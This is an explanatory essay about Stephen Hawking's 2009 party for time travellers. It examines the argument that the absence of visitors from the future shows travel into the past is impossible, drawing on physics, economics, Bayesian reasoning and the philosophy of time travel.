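# Hawking's party for time travellers and the argument from their absence

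## The party of 28 June 2009

On 28 June 2009 the British physicist Stephen Hawking (1942–2018) held a reception at the University of Cambridge for people from the future. He released the invitation only after the party was over, so that anyone who learned of it from the invitation would have to travel back in time to attend. Nobody came. Hawking later called this experimental evidence that time travel, in the sense of travel into the past, is not possible.

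### The room and the invitation

Hawking held the party at his college, Gonville and Caius, and a crew filmed it for *Into the Universe with Stephen Hawking*, a 2010 Discovery Channel series. Atlas Obscura's *When Stephen Hawking Threw a Cocktail Party for Time Travelers* describes footage of balloons on the walls, three trays of canapés and a large banner reading "Welcome, Time Travellers". The champagne was Krug, in a pyramid of glasses, and VinePair's *That Time Stephen Hawking Threw a Champagne Party for Time Travelers* estimates that there were about ten bottles. Waiters open the champagne while Hawking sits in a suit, and the food goes uneaten. "What a shame," he says in the film. He had been hoping that a future Miss Universe would come.

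The invitation begins, "You are cordially invited to a reception for Time Travellers." According to The Vintage News, it names Professor Stephen Hawking as host and the University of Cambridge as the place, with no RSVP. It gives the latitude and longitude, 52° 12′ 21″ N, 0° 7′ 4.7″ E, instead of a street address, and the time as 12:00 UT instead of a local hour. UT is Universal Time, the world standard based on the Greenwich meridian, with no allowance for summer time. The college and perhaps Cambridge itself might be gone in some thousands of years, but anyone who still understood the coordinates could locate the spot to within about thirty metres.

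Hawking made the invitation public only after the party and hoped that copies of it would last. Somebody in a distant century could then find one and use a time machine to reach Cambridge at the stated hour. No stranger could have known where to go on the day without travelling back in time, so a guest's arrival would have been enough to prove that they had done so.

The secrecy was never complete. The camera crew and the people pouring the champagne knew about the party, so if a stranger had walked in, a sceptic would first have asked about a leak. Secrecy guarded only against a false guest and added nothing to the meaning of an empty room, which depended far more on people learning of the invitation afterwards. Hawking therefore still had to publish it, even though he knew the outcome by the end of the day. If he had left the invitation in a drawer, nobody in the future could have heard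 of the party, and that alone would have explained the lack of guests.

The party was set for 12:00 UT, which was 1 p.m. in Cambridge because Britain keeps summer time in June, but The Vintage News describes a shot of a grandfather clock ticking towards five. Both times fit if Hawking waited nearly four hours. The physicist Paul Sutter writes in Discover's *Stephen Hawking's Time Travel Party* that he waited a few hours, and Hawking said only that he sat there "a long time". Perhaps the clock was wrong, or the crew shot the scene when it suited them. Filming at another time would matter a little, since a punctual guest would have aimed for 1 p.m. and had no reason to try any other time. The long wait is the simpler explanation and probably the right one.

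### When the invitation became public

Retellings disagree about when the invitation went out. Specktor (2018), in *Stephen Hawking's Memorial Might Have Time Travelers in Attendance*, says it was the next day. Walfisz, in *The day Stephen Hawking threw a time traveller party*, says only that it went out after the party, and the Science Museum Group's catalogue entry for a later print, *Time Travellers invitation*, is no more exact. Other writers put it years later. According to Now I Know's *You Can’t Be Late To This Party*, Hawking told nobody for about three years, and Designboom says the invitations were printed and shared only after four.

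The late dates are wrong, because Hawking presents the invitation on screen in the 2010 series. IFLScience quotes him offering viewers "the exact coordinates of time and space". The episode, "Time Travel", first aired on 25 April 2010, according to TVmaze's page for *Into the Universe with Stephen Hawking*. The confusion arose because Hawking told the story to reporters in Seattle in 2012 and the designer Peter Dean turned the invitation into a poster in 2013.

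Specktor's statement that Hawking sent the invitation the "next day" is harder to judge. Specktor does not say to whom Hawking sent it, or how, and the copies catalogued by the Science Museum and the auction house Christie's were both printed in 2013. The earliest publication with a firm date is therefore the broadcast, almost ten months after the party. The test requires only that the invitation was published after 28 June 2009.

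Dean's poster is also part of the experiment, since a guest can only come if a copy survives. He had 100 copies printed in London on a Victorian hand press, and they were advertised with the claim that owning one could help to prove time travel possible. Dean gave Hawking two copies, and KITE, the poster's publisher, reports that one of them hung on the wall next to Hawking's desk. According to Spear's, another invitation sold for £11,250 at the sale of items from Hawking's estate. People tend to look after things that cost that much, so that copy is more likely to survive.

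The evidence for what happened at the party is Hawking's word and the film. Hawking is the source for the claims that the invitation stayed private until afterwards and that nobody came during the hours the editors cut. Atlas Obscura, The Vintage News and Walfisz quote nobody else who was present. This is thin documentation for an experiment, but it is hard to see why anyone would have hidden a guest, since a visitor from the future would have made a much better programme.

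An obvious place to look for more about the party is Graham Farmelo's authorised biography, *Hawking: His Life and Work*, published on 24 September 2026 after six years of research. The great find that Farmelo described to Highfield (2026), in *It practically broke me*, was a set of journals, half of them in code, that Hawking's father kept until he died in the 1980s. These do not help with the party. Production papers from the series or a waiter's memories would be more useful.

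### Travelling forward and travelling back

Travel into the future is uncontroversial physics. According to Einstein's special theory of relativity of 1905, a moving clock runs slow compared with clocks that stay behind. If the people at home measure a time *t* for a round trip at a steady speed *v*, the traveller's watch records only

τ = *t* √(1 − *v*²/*c*²),

where *c* is the speed of light. At 98 per cent of the speed of light the square root is about 0.2. A crew that is away for ten years by the calendar therefore comes home only two years older, and has in effect skipped eight years. Physicists call this time dilation.

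Time dilation cannot take a ship into the past, however powerful its engine. As *v* approaches *c*, the square root shrinks towards zero but never turns negative, so the ship always gets back after it left. Hawking made the same distinction in a newspaper article in the spring of 2010, which HuffPost's *Ever wondered if--and how--you could build a time machine?* summarised as saying that one can travel into the future but not back to the past.

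Travel into the past requires spacetime to have an unusual shape. Spacetime is space and time combined into one four-dimensional whole, in which every event has a position and a date, and a person's life is a line. The line is "timelike" if the person always moves slower than light. In the flat spacetime of special relativity, every timelike line runs from earlier to later. But in general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity, matter and energy bend spacetime, and with enough bending of the right kind, a timelike line can loop back to its own beginning.

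A closed timelike curve is a path through spacetime that never exceeds the speed of light locally yet returns to its starting place and time. Someone who followed one would see their watch tick forward all the way, but near the end of the loop they would be at a time before they set out. In 1948 the logician Kurt Gödel found a solution of Einstein's equations that contains such curves, in which all the matter in the universe rotates. His solution shows that the equations permit these curves, but it doesn't suggest where to look for one, because his universe does not expand and ours does. Hawking joked that the technical name was useful as code, since no government agency could be seen to spend public money on time travel.

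Hawking imagined his guest arriving through a wormhole, a hypothetical short tunnel between two distant regions of spacetime, with an opening called a mouth at each end. Einstein and Nathan Rosen worked out the mathematics of one at Princeton in the 1930s, according to *Stephen Hawking* (White, 2002). In *How to build a time machine* (2010), Hawking wrote that wormholes are all around us, forming and vanishing at a scale of a billion-trillion-trillionth of a centimetre, and that some scientists think it may be possible to capture one and enlarge it. He put this more firmly than the evidence allows, because nobody has ever observed a wormhole.

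A tunnel through space becomes a tunnel through time if its mouths age differently, which time dilation can cause. Suppose one mouth stays in Cambridge while a spaceship tows the other away in 2100, at 98 per cent of the speed of light, and brings it back in 2110. The towed mouth has aged only two years, so a clock fixed to it reads 2102. The tunnel has stayed short throughout, and for anyone looking through it the clocks at its two ends still agree. The towed mouth therefore opens onto Cambridge as it was in 2102, and a person who steps into it in 2110 walks out of the other mouth eight years earlier.

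All this assumes that a wormhole would stay open and survive the process. Hawking thought something would always go wrong. In his chronology protection conjecture of 1992, he had proposed that the laws of physics prevent closed timelike curves from appearing.

### What Hawking made of the result

Hawking had drawn his conclusion well before the party. In an interview for the television programme *Talk Asia*, which Slice of SciFi (2006) transcribed, the presenter asked him whether people could ever use wormholes to travel through time. Hawking answered that if we could travel through wormholes, we could use them to go back in time, and that since we have not seen anyone from the future, he did not believe either would ever be possible. The party applied this general observation to a single afternoon gathering.

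On camera he sounded more hopeful. He said he hoped that copies of the invitation, in one form or another, would "survive for many thousands of years", and that someone might one day use a wormhole time machine to come to his party. It is a strange hope to express after the event because, as Atlas Obscura points out, if the invitation is ever going to reach a time traveller, one or two should have been there already.

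Hawking's best-remembered line about the party dates from 2012, when a reporter at the Seattle Science Festival asked what it would take to make time travel a reality. He first explained that we can go forward in time with a fast rocket and that general relativity seems to offer a way back, but that warping spacetime that much would probably set off a bolt of radiation that would destroy the ship and perhaps spacetime itself. He then brought up the party, saying, "I have experimental evidence that time travel is not possible." He was joking to a room full of journalists, so he may not have meant "experimental" strictly.

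His last account is more careful. *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, which came out in 2018 after his death, has a chapter on time travel, the sixth, and it closes with a short note on whether there is any point in hosting such a party. Hawking writes that he was "disappointed, but not surprised", because he had shown that time travel is impossible if general relativity is correct and energy density is positive. He adds that he would have been delighted to find one of his assumptions wrong. (The Science Museum Group has him "gleeful" at the lack of guests, so either his mood or his memory of it changed.)

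That "if" matters because Hawking knew the condition on energy was open to doubt. Earlier in the same chapter, he explains that under quantum theory some regions can have a negative energy density if positive energy elsewhere makes up for it, and he concludes that our present understanding does not rule out travel into the past. His unqualified verdict in Seattle goes further than this conclusion.

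Time travellers could also apply to attend Hawking's memorial service. After his death on 14 March 2018, the Stephen Hawking Foundation held a ballot for 1,000 places at the service in Westminster Abbey on 15 June, and a London blogger noticed that the application form accepted years of birth up to 2038. The Foundation told the BBC that it could not exclude time travel, which nobody had disproved to its satisfaction. The astrophysicist Sarah Bridle said in a radio interview about the ballot that Hawking had stayed curious about time travel even after his party (University of Manchester, *Stephen Hawking and time travel*).

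About 12,000 people from more than 50 countries applied, and as far as Walfisz could tell, none of them was born after Hawking died. The ballot was a weaker test than the party. The Foundation had announced the service in advance, so anyone alive in May 2018 could select 2035 as their birth year as a joke, and a real time traveller would have needed a way to prove their date of birth.

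## The argument from the absence of visitors

Hawking's party was a small test of an older and broader argument. If people are ever going to travel into the past, some of them ought to have turned up by now, and as far as anyone knows, none have. The argument from absence has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If anyone ever achieves backward time travel, some travellers will reach our time.
2. If travellers reach our time, we will notice them.
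3. We have noticed none.
4. Therefore nobody ever achieves backward time travel.

The reasoning is valid, so anyone who accepts the premises must accept the conclusion. Few people dispute that we have noticed no visitors. Critics question whether travellers would reach our time, and whether we would recognise them if they did.

We might expect some visitors because humanity may have a very long future. Jackson (2025), in *Where Are All The Tourists From 3025?*, finds it strange that not one of the billions or trillions of people still to be born has come back and made themselves known. There is less reason to expect that we would notice them. When a student wrote to the website AskPhilosophers about a professor who had used the argument in class, the philosopher Allen Stairs (2008) replied that it was "a terrible argument", partly because visitors might already be here and blending in.

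### "Never" and "cannot"

Even if the argument works, it shows only that backward time travel never happens. Hawking told the reporters in Seattle that it is "not possible", a stronger claim that the premises do not support. Many things never happen although no law of nature forbids them. There is probably no solid gold sphere a mile wide anywhere in the universe, and there may never be one, but only because nobody has that much gold. A mile-wide sphere of uranium-235, however, is physically impossible because it would explode long before anyone finished it.

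The philosopher Norman Swartz (1993) argues in *Time Travel* that the lack of visitors "strongly suggests" that nobody will ever find a way back, and that this in turn suggests that travel into the past is physically impossible. This has some merit as a guess. If people wanted time machines for a million years and never managed to build one, a law of nature would neatly explain their failure. But a war that ended civilisation next century would also explain the lack of visitors, a possibility Swartz mentions.

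In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Time Travel*, the philosopher Nicholas Smith takes the argument's conclusion to be only that backward time travel will not occur, and still judges the argument weak because it supports even that poorly. In his *Notes to Time Travel* he also calls the conclusion weak, meaning that it claims little.

### From Fulmer to Hawking's tourists

Smith's notes trace the argument to a 1980 article by Gilbert Fulmer, "Understanding time travel". The philosopher Paul Horwich put it as a question on the first page of his 1987 book *Asymmetries in Time*: if the technology will ever exist, "why haven't we encountered visitors from the future?"

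Hawking ended the eight pages of theory in his 1992 paper *Chronology protection conjecture* with one sentence of observation. He wrote that there was also "strong experimental evidence" for the conjecture, namely that "we have not been invaded by hordes of tourists from the future". He made the same claim in Seattle twenty years later, and he was probably joking both times. Because the conjecture is about what the laws of physics allow, the argument concludes that people cannot travel to the past, not just that they never do.

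The word "hordes" makes the observation safer, because we can be much surer that there are no crowds of time travellers than that there has never been a single discreet one. It also weakens the inference, because a lack of crowds counts only against time travel that is cheap and popular. Hawking had also noted, five pages earlier, that warping spacetime in the way he was considering would not let anyone travel back to before the warping began. If tourists depended on a machine of that kind built in the year 3000, they could not have visited the twentieth century.

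### The evidence of interest rates

After Fulmer and before Horwich, the finance professor Marc Reinganum (1986) argued in *Is time travel impossible?* that time travellers would have a detectable effect on interest rates, so his version of the argument does not require anyone to spot a traveller.

Suppose someone from the 2500s goes back 500 years and puts £1 in a bank at 3 per cent. By the date they set out from, it has grown to

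£1 × 1.03⁵⁰⁰ ≈ £2.6 million.

An ordinary saver would have to wait 500 years for the money, but a time traveller can skip the wait, collect it, take it back in time and deposit it again. In Reinganum's own example, $100 deposited in 1985 at 10 per cent is worth $194.87 in 1992, and someone who can travel between the two dates at no cost can do this repeatedly without limit.

Economists call this kind of riskless profit arbitrage, and they expect competition to remove it. If many travellers brought their savings to the same banks, the banks would have more deposits than they could use and would cut the rate they paid. The travellers would stop only when the rate reached zero. Reinganum points out that this holds even if nobody invents the machine for another 500 years, since its owners would still come back to the 1980s for the interest. Rates in the 1980s were well above zero, so he concludes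 that nobody will ever invent an inexpensive time machine.

Reinganum's argument against time travellers works as well with the negative interest rates that several central banks set in the 2010s as with the high rates of his own day. If an asset falls from $100 to $50, a traveller can buy it at the later date, carry it back and sell it for $100.

The argument is clever because travellers would have a financial motive to come, and their trading would show up in prices. But it assumes that travel is free and that many owners of time machines compete. Reinganum admits that a single owner might hold back, as a monopolist does, to keep the interest rate worth exploiting. He argues that, given unlimited time, the profits would exceed any fixed fare, but this requires a bank, a currency and a legal system that last as long as the deposit. He also assumes that the machine can go to any date. The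 interest rate of 1986 is not evidence against a machine that cannot reach 1986.

*Why the Future Is Not Trading* (2026) applies the same idea to prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if a particular event happens. Traders who already knew the result would keep buying until the price reflected certainty, but prices generally do not do this before the event. The paper presents this as far better evidence than Hawking's party, for two reasons. The first, which is a good one, is that the party occupied one point in spacetime, which might not lie on any closed timelike curve, whereas markets are open on many dates. The second is that a rational traveller would have skipped the party because there was no money in it. This is less convincing, since many people would give up an afternoon's profit to meet Hawking.

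### Fermi's question

In an interview for NOVA's *Sagan on Time Travel*, the astronomer Carl Sagan called Hawking's argument "very dubious". It reminded him of the claim that there can be no intelligent life elsewhere, because otherwise the Earth would be "awash in aliens".

That claim is usually called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked some colleagues in 1950 where everybody was. *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) reduces it to two premises, that there are no extraterrestrials in the Solar System and that they have had more than enough time to get here, in person or by sending probes. Both arguments start from an absence of visitors and need a reason to expect some, and a single confirmed visitor would refute either.

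Fermi himself seems to have been making a different point. According to *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (2016), one of the colleagues clearly remembered him questioning whether interstellar travel was feasible, and none of them reported that he doubted that aliens exist. His question about feasibility fits time travel better, because few people doubt that the future will have inhabitants, but they may not be able to travel back.

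Aliens may take millions of years to cross the Galaxy, so the paradox depends on their having had a long head start. If time machines can go to any date, time travellers need no head start, because people from the year 3000 and the year 3,000,000 could arrive on the same afternoon. Their absence would then be more surprising than that of the aliens.

Other differences make the absence of time travellers less surprising than the absence of alien visitors. We know that spacecraft work, and a civilisation that set out early enough could be here by now, but we don't know whether a time machine could reach a date before it was built. The Galaxy may also contain many separate civilisations, so any explanation for the lack of alien visitors has to cover all of them. Human time travellers would all come from one civilisation, so a single disaster could prevent every visit.

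Astronomers estimate the number of detectable civilisations with the Drake equation, which multiplies factors such as the fraction of planets where intelligence emerges. In *Stephen Hawking Throws A Party*, the science-fiction columnist Kelly imagines a "Hawking Equation" that would estimate the chance of anyone developing time travel in the same way. A similar calculation shows how much the party could prove.

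### The weight of an empty room

Suppose that before the party somebody puts the chance that people will ever achieve backward time travel at 10 per cent. Call this *p*. Let *q* be the chance that a recognised guest comes to the party if people do achieve it. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the chance that remains after an empty room is

*p*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *pq*).

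The numerator is the chance that time travel is achievable in practice but no guest comes, and the denominator is the chance that no guest comes for any reason. If *q* is 0.9, the result is 0.01/0.91, or 1.1 per cent, so the empty room almost rules out practical time travel. If *q* is 0.005, the result is 0.0995/0.9995, or 9.95 per cent, which is almost unchanged from the initial 10 per cent.

The low figure is easy to reach, because several things all have to go right before a guest can walk in. The numbers here are only illustrative:

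| What has to happen | Chance |
|---|---|
| A record of the invitation survives | 0.5 |
| A time traveller learns of it | 0.5 |
| The machine can reach 2009 | 0.1 |
| Someone chooses to come | 0.2 |
| All four | 0.005 |

Other guesses are possible, but the party is a strong test only if they are very optimistic. Assuming that the machine could certainly reach 2009 raises *q* to 0.05, and the probability after seeing the empty room is still 9.5 per cent. For *q* to reach 0.9, each of the four factors would have to be about 0.97.

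Hawking's late invitations do not improve this, since they guarded only against impostors. Suppose that advance publicity would have given a convincing impostor a 1 in 100 chance of appearing. With *q* at 0.005, a guest would then have raised the probability of time travel from 10 per cent to only about 14. If secrecy cut the chance of an impostor to 1 in 100,000, the same guest would have raised it to about 98 per cent. An empty room lowers it to 9.95 per cent in either case, because impostors are equally likely to stay away whether or not anyone ever builds a time machine.

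The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2005) raised this question in *Time Traveler Convention*, four years before the party, when students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) were about to hold a convention for time travellers. He asked his blog's readers whether they should be less confident in time travel if no time travellers came, and whether their confidence should fall by the same amount if the organisers announced a date that had already passed. By the calculation above, it should, provided *q* stays the same. One reader thought *q* would not stay the same, because people would already know that nobody had come and would not get excited enough to publicise the event. That would be a serious problem for most hosts, but Hawking could publicise his party through his television series.

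### Other searches

The MIT convention took place on 7 May 2005. Its organiser, the graduate student Amal Dorai, got the idea from a line in the comic strip *Cat and Girl* saying that technically you would need only one time traveller convention. Travellers from every future century could choose the same evening. Bell reports in *Back to the Future at MIT* that more than 450 people came to wait for them.

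Because Dorai announced the convention beforehand, he could not rely on secrecy to rule out impostors, so he asked guests to bring proof, such as a cure for cancer or a cold fusion reactor. This is a reasonable substitute, though a brilliant contemporary could in principle have supplied either. Somebody emailed from Oxford to say he would slip a card into an eleventh-century manuscript, which would have helped the invitation to last. Bell reported in The Harvard Crimson that there were no confirmed guests from the future. Dorai had told the Mail & Guardian, in *Time-travel convention hopes to lure visitors from future* (2005), that the chance of anybody coming was small but that a visit would be one of the biggest events in human history.

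The physicists Nemiroff and Wilson (2013), in *Searching the Internet for evidence of time travelers*, looked for travellers who had given themselves away by accident. Someone visiting 2008, for example, might have mentioned online something nobody yet knew about. The search terms had to be new, distinctive and likely to stay famous, so they chose "Comet ISON", which astronomers discovered in September 2012, and "Pope Francis", a name no pope had used before March 2013.

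Their most complete search was of Twitter, because its posts went back to 2006 and users could not backdate them. They found hundreds of mentions of the comet and thousands of the pope. They judged the only early candidate, a tweet advertising a blog post about a possible Pope Francis, to be speculation. They could also check what visitors to NASA's *Astronomy Picture of the Day* had typed into its search box between January 2006 and March 2009, because Nemiroff edited the site. As a control they looked for "M31", the catalogue name of the Andromeda galaxy, which appeared several times on a typical day. "ISON" appeared only a handful of times, always as a misspelling or something irrelevant.

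Finally, in September 2013, they publicly asked time travellers to send a tweet or an email, dated August 2013 or earlier, containing either "#ICanChangeThePast2" or "#ICannotChangeThePast2". They had searched for the first hashtag in August and found nothing, so if it later appeared in an old message, the past must have changed. They did not search for the second in advance, because a message containing it could have existed all along. They received no message with either hashtag.

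This search was better than the party in some ways, because looking for accidental traces did not depend on an invitation surviving, and the request would have worked even if only information could travel back. But a traveller still had to mention one of two topics in one of a few places, and the comet was an unlucky choice because it broke up as it passed the Sun in November 2013. Nemiroff and Wilson accept that their results are "by no means proof" that time travellers are not among us.

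These failures are not independent, because every search needs a machine that can reach our time. If the machine cannot, all the searches will fail. If the searches were independent and each had a 0.005 chance of success, about 460 failures would reduce the original 10 per cent to 1.1. But if the chance that the machine can come back this far is 0.1, even a perfect search that went on for ever would reduce it only to 9.1.

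## Explanations that leave time travel possible

A time machine of the kind general relativity describes cannot take anyone to a time before it existed, so one built after Hawking's 2009 party could not bring anyone to it. As far as we know, nobody had built one by then, which is the best reason to doubt that any machine could have brought guests. This limit contradicts the first premise of the argument from absence, that some travellers would reach our time.

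### The construction limit

Suppose the towed wormhole can become a time machine, and engineers make it in 2100. This time the ship travels at 99.5 per cent of the speed of light, so its ten-year round trip lasts one year on board. Anyone who enters the travelling mouth when it returns in 2110 will come out of the home mouth in 2101, nine years earlier.

A traveller always comes out on the date shown by a clock fixed to the travelling mouth. That clock started in 2100 and has only run forwards, so the wormhole cannot take anyone to a date before 2100. Repeated trips do not help. A traveller in 2500 could step in, come out in 2491, walk back to the travelling mouth and step in again, but after 44 passes they would be in 2104, when the travelling mouth was still in space. Waiting for it until 2110 would get them to 2101, and flying out to meet the ship would gain a few months at most.

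Shoshany (2019) gives the general condition in *Lectures on Faster-than-Light Travel and Time Travel*. If the clocks at the two mouths differ by *T* years and the mouths are *L* light years apart, a closed timelike curve forms once *L* is less than *T*. The traveller can then go back *T* years through the wormhole and return to the starting mouth through ordinary space in less than *T* years. The engineers could also create the clock difference by leaving one mouth near a strong source of gravity, where clocks run slow too. A larger *T* sends the traveller further back on each trip, but the earliest possible arrival is still 2100.

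In the 1992 paper, Hawking ruled out trips to before the warping began because that part of history is "already fixed". He applied the same idea to the missing visitors in a public lecture, *Space and Time Warps* (Hawking, 1999). We have observed that the past is not warped enough for time travel, he said, but the future is open, so people may learn to warp spacetime later and still be unable to come back to the present. He said this would explain why tourists from the future have not overrun us. It could also explain why no time travellers came to his party ten years later.

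The limit would not apply to an older machine. A suitable wormhole might have formed naturally, or another civilisation might have built one long ago. It would also have to be close enough for travellers to reach Cambridge in time. If it were a thousand light years away, they would have to come out of it by about the year 1009.

Hawking partly answered this in his lecture. Some solutions of Einstein's equations allow travel into the past from the beginning, including Gödel's rotating universe and one in which two cosmic strings, hypothetical threads of enormous tension, rush past each other. Hawking said we have no reason to think our universe is like that, because all the evidence is that it began without the necessary warping. This is a good answer about the universe as a whole, but astronomers could easily have missed one small wormhole. The construction limit therefore guarantees that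 no time travellers would come to the party if all time machines are human inventions, but makes their absence only very likely if some are not.

The limit may also not apply to signals. *Time Travel and Computing* (Moravec, 1991) describes a device based on a 1945 theory by the physicists John Wheeler and Richard Feynman, in which light waves have counterparts that run backwards in time. If the theory is right, a special reflector might cancel a beam of light at the moment it left the lamp. Someone who set up the reflector in 2100, 91 light years from Cambridge, could then dim a lamp in Cambridge that was pointed in that direction in 2009. This is very speculative, and the device would send a signal rather than a person.

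### A single fixed history

If there is only one history, even a machine that can reach 2009 cannot bring guests to a party that nobody attended. The philosopher David Lewis defended this view of the past in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (1976), which most later philosophers of time travel have started from. He imagines a man called Tim who hates his grandfather and travels back to 1921 to shoot him. Tim has a good rifle, plenty of practice and a clear view. But his grandfather died in bed in 1957, so Tim must fail, for "some commonplace reason" such as a sudden noise or a loss of nerve.

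Lewis argues that the 1921 in which Grandfather survived is the same 1921 in which Tim is waiting with his rifle. Tim can affect that year, since he was there and people may have noticed him, but he cannot make it different from how it was. Wasserman (2026), in an article marking fifty years of Lewis's paper and with the same title, *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, adds that if a traveller is going to arrive in the past, his arrival is already a fact before he gets into the machine.

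The same applies to Hawking's party on 28 June 2009. If nobody came, no time traveller will ever change that, however long the invitation circulates. Someone in the year 3000 may find a copy and set off in a machine that can go back far enough, but they will not reach the party.

The party could still be an informative test if history is fixed, just as doctors can learn from last year's medical trials although the results cannot change. A single fixed history is compatible with every premise of the argument from absence, and it gives no reason to expect an empty room rather than a full one. If guests had come, the film would show them, and their visit would be as fixed as their absence is now.

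A fixed history makes the empty room harder to explain if many people were able and eager to come, because each of them must have failed for a separate reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a related argument by Horwich. If travellers kept trying to kill their younger selves, a long run of coincidences, such as jammed guns and slips on banana skins, would have to stop them, and we have never seen such a run. Horwich concluded that time travel is very improbable. But guests could have come to the party without contradicting anything, so a simpler explanation is more likely, namely that few people tried or that none had a machine that could get there.

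Hawking also objected in the 1999 lecture that a fixed history would leave us completely determined and unable to change our minds: "So much for free will." Lewis had already answered this objection by arguing that whether Tim can kill Grandfather depends on which facts we consider. He can given his rifle and skill, but not given that Grandfather lived until 1957. The same is true of any ordinary sniper whose target survives, and we don't normally think that such a sniper lacks free will.

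### Branching histories

The other possibility is that time travel produces a new history. As Shoshany explains it, the universe splits whenever somebody travels into the past. The traveller leaves one history and arrives in another, which is identical to the first until the arrival and may differ afterwards. A guest from the year 3000 would then join a second Hawking at a second party, while the first Hawking would still have no guests. This too denies the first premise, because travellers reach a copy of our time, not our time itself.

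Kelly suggests that we may live in the original timeline, the one that travellers leave. If so, no traveller could have come to Hawking's party. But we need a reason to think that we are in the original timeline. If a thousand people each set off for the party and each started a new timeline by arriving, a thousand Hawkings would have a guest and only one would not. Unless the original timeline counts for more than the others, any particular Hawking should have expected a guest.

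The physicist David Deutsch developed a version based on quantum mechanics, which Shoshany illustrates with a paradox. In simplified form, a bit with the value 0 or 1 comes out of a time machine, a device flips it, and the flipped bit enters the machine to become the one that came out. If the bit's value is *y*, this requires

*y* = 1 − *y*,

which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies. Deutsch's solution is to allow a mixture of the two values. If the bit is 0 with probability ½ and 1 with probability ½, flipping it leaves the mixture unchanged. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, half of the histories contain a 0 and half a 1, and the bit crosses from one kind to the other.

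The bit can be replaced with a traveller who will go to Hawking's party only if the records show that nobody came. In half of the histories the room is empty and the traveller later sets out, and in the other half a guest arrives and nobody later sets out. The chance of seeing an empty room is therefore ½, so an empty room is only weak evidence against time travel.

According to Hawking, Deutsch misread the physics when he claimed support from Feynman's "sum over histories", the idea that the universe has every possible history, each with its own probability. Each history is "complete and self contained", and includes both the curved spacetime and the objects in it. A rocket that goes round a closed timelike curve is still in the history it started from, so that history has to be consistent. Hawking concluded that Feynman's idea supports a single consistent history for each traveller.

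This is a strong objection to using Feynman's idea, but it does not show that histories never branch. The larger difficulty is that nobody has explained how they would branch. Shoshany wrote in 2019 that no well-defined mathematical model of branching spacetime resolved the paradoxes. It was unclear what would cause the split or where it would happen, since a traveller on a closed timelike curve moves smoothly round a loop with no obvious beginning or end.

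### Time travel that removes itself

Jackson, a computer scientist at the University of Edinburgh, assumes that time machines are possible, affordable and able to reach our time, and that travellers can change the past. He argues that they would keep changing it until it contained no time machines.

His model ignores everything about a history except *j*, the number of time machines that people ever build in it. Travellers alter events, and some of the alterations add a machine to the history or remove one. Jackson assumes that *j* changes by one at a time, that it is as likely to go up as down, and that it changes more often when there are more machines. The rate in each direction is

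α = β*j* / (2(*j* + 1)),

where β sets the overall pace. When *j* is zero the rate is zero, because there are no travellers to change anything. He also sets a maximum for *j*, since every machine takes space and time to build and the universe will not stay usable for ever.

The number of machines then behaves like the money of a gambler who bets £1 at a time on a fair coin in a casino that caps winnings. The gambler may do well for a while but eventually runs out of money. Likewise, every history in the model eventually reaches zero machines and stays there. Jackson proves this and confirms it with simulations. In one, which starts with three machines and allows at most four, the number falls to zero quickly. In another, which starts with 100 and allows at most 499, it takes much longer. On his assumptions, reaching zero takes an average of 15 changes in the first case and 89,800 in the second.

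People at home would not notice the wait. A traveller can spend years in other centuries and return at the moment of departure, so Jackson treats the traveller's time, which he calls "orthogonal time", as taking up none of ours. However often travellers rewrite history, we experience only the final version, in which nobody ever builds a time machine and the room is certain to be empty. Jackson can therefore accept every premise of the argument from absence, and accept that time travel never happens, while rejecting only Hawking's further claim that it is impossible.

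The science-fiction writer Larry Niven had reached this conclusion by 1971, though Jackson learned of Niven's law only after releasing his first draft. The law is that if a universe allows both time travel and changes to the past, "no time machine will be invented in that universe". Moravec explains that a message to the past alters everything after it, including the sending of the message, and the altered message changes history again. This continues until history reaches an equilibrium, and the simplest equilibrium is one in which nobody sends a message.

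The fair coin matters less to Jackson's mathematics than it seems, because even a gambler with a coin loaded in their favour will go broke if winnings are capped and time is unlimited. The mathematics does require unlimited time, which Jackson considers his most doubtful assumption, since no car runs for ever. He answers that cars last longer than they used to, and that a time machine could always go back to its own time for repairs. He also admits that a future government might forbid all changes to the past, which would reduce β to zero and stop the process.

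The model makes every history with a time machine unstable, which is a more serious problem. Moravec allows for consistent loops, in which a traveller's actions help to bring about the journey. If a guest at Hawking's party had inspired the research that led to the guest's own machine, that history would contain a machine and would not have to change. Jackson's formula rules out such stable histories because the rate is above zero whenever *j* is at least one.

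The last step, from one machine to none, is also doubtful. *A Loophole in Niven's Law* (2005), a blog post written a few hours before the MIT convention, points out that a traveller can stop a lone inventor but not millions of people who all have the knowledge and the materials. Lewis would reject the whole process, because 2009 either contains a guest or does not, and this cannot change. One version of 2009 could replace another only if there were a second kind of time in which the replacement happened. Orthogonal time is supposed to be that second time, but Jackson introduces it as the time a traveller experiences, and different travellers would experience different amounts. He calls the model speculative and offers it only as an alternative to concluding that time travel is impossible.

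### Lost records, lack of interest and concealment

Future people may also have stayed away for ordinary reasons, which make an empty room more likely but not certain. In Discover, Sutter imagines an ancient Sumerian philosopher who held a party for time travellers and wrote the invitation on clay tablets, none of which survived. Hawking's invitation may disappear in the same way. This would explain the empty party, but not why we have never noticed a time traveller anywhere else, so it does not challenge the premises of the wider argument.

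Sutter also suggests that humanity may destroy itself, never be clever enough to work out time travel, or move on to other questions. Like Jackson's model, these explanations undermine only the inference that time travel is impossible because it never happens. Extinction would explain the absence of visitors only if it came before anyone built a machine that could reach us, since people who had already built one could still have visited.

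The first premise would be false if cost or lack of interest kept time travellers away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that time travel may be so expensive, difficult or dangerous that few people do it, and that our period may not be high on their list. High costs could keep the numbers down. Lack of interest is a less convincing explanation if many people can travel in time, because historians already spend whole careers studying years less eventful than 2009.

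Time travellers might conceal themselves, in which case the second premise, that we would notice them, would be false. Hawking replied in 1999 that even if there were good reasons to keep us in ignorance, somebody would be bound to "show off" and tell "us poor benighted peasants" the secret. The strength of this reply depends on the number of visitors. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the secret away, ten visitors would have a 99 per cent chance of keeping it, while 10,000 would have almost no chance. The party was unlikely to detect discreet visitors, who would probably have avoided a filmed reception for time travellers.

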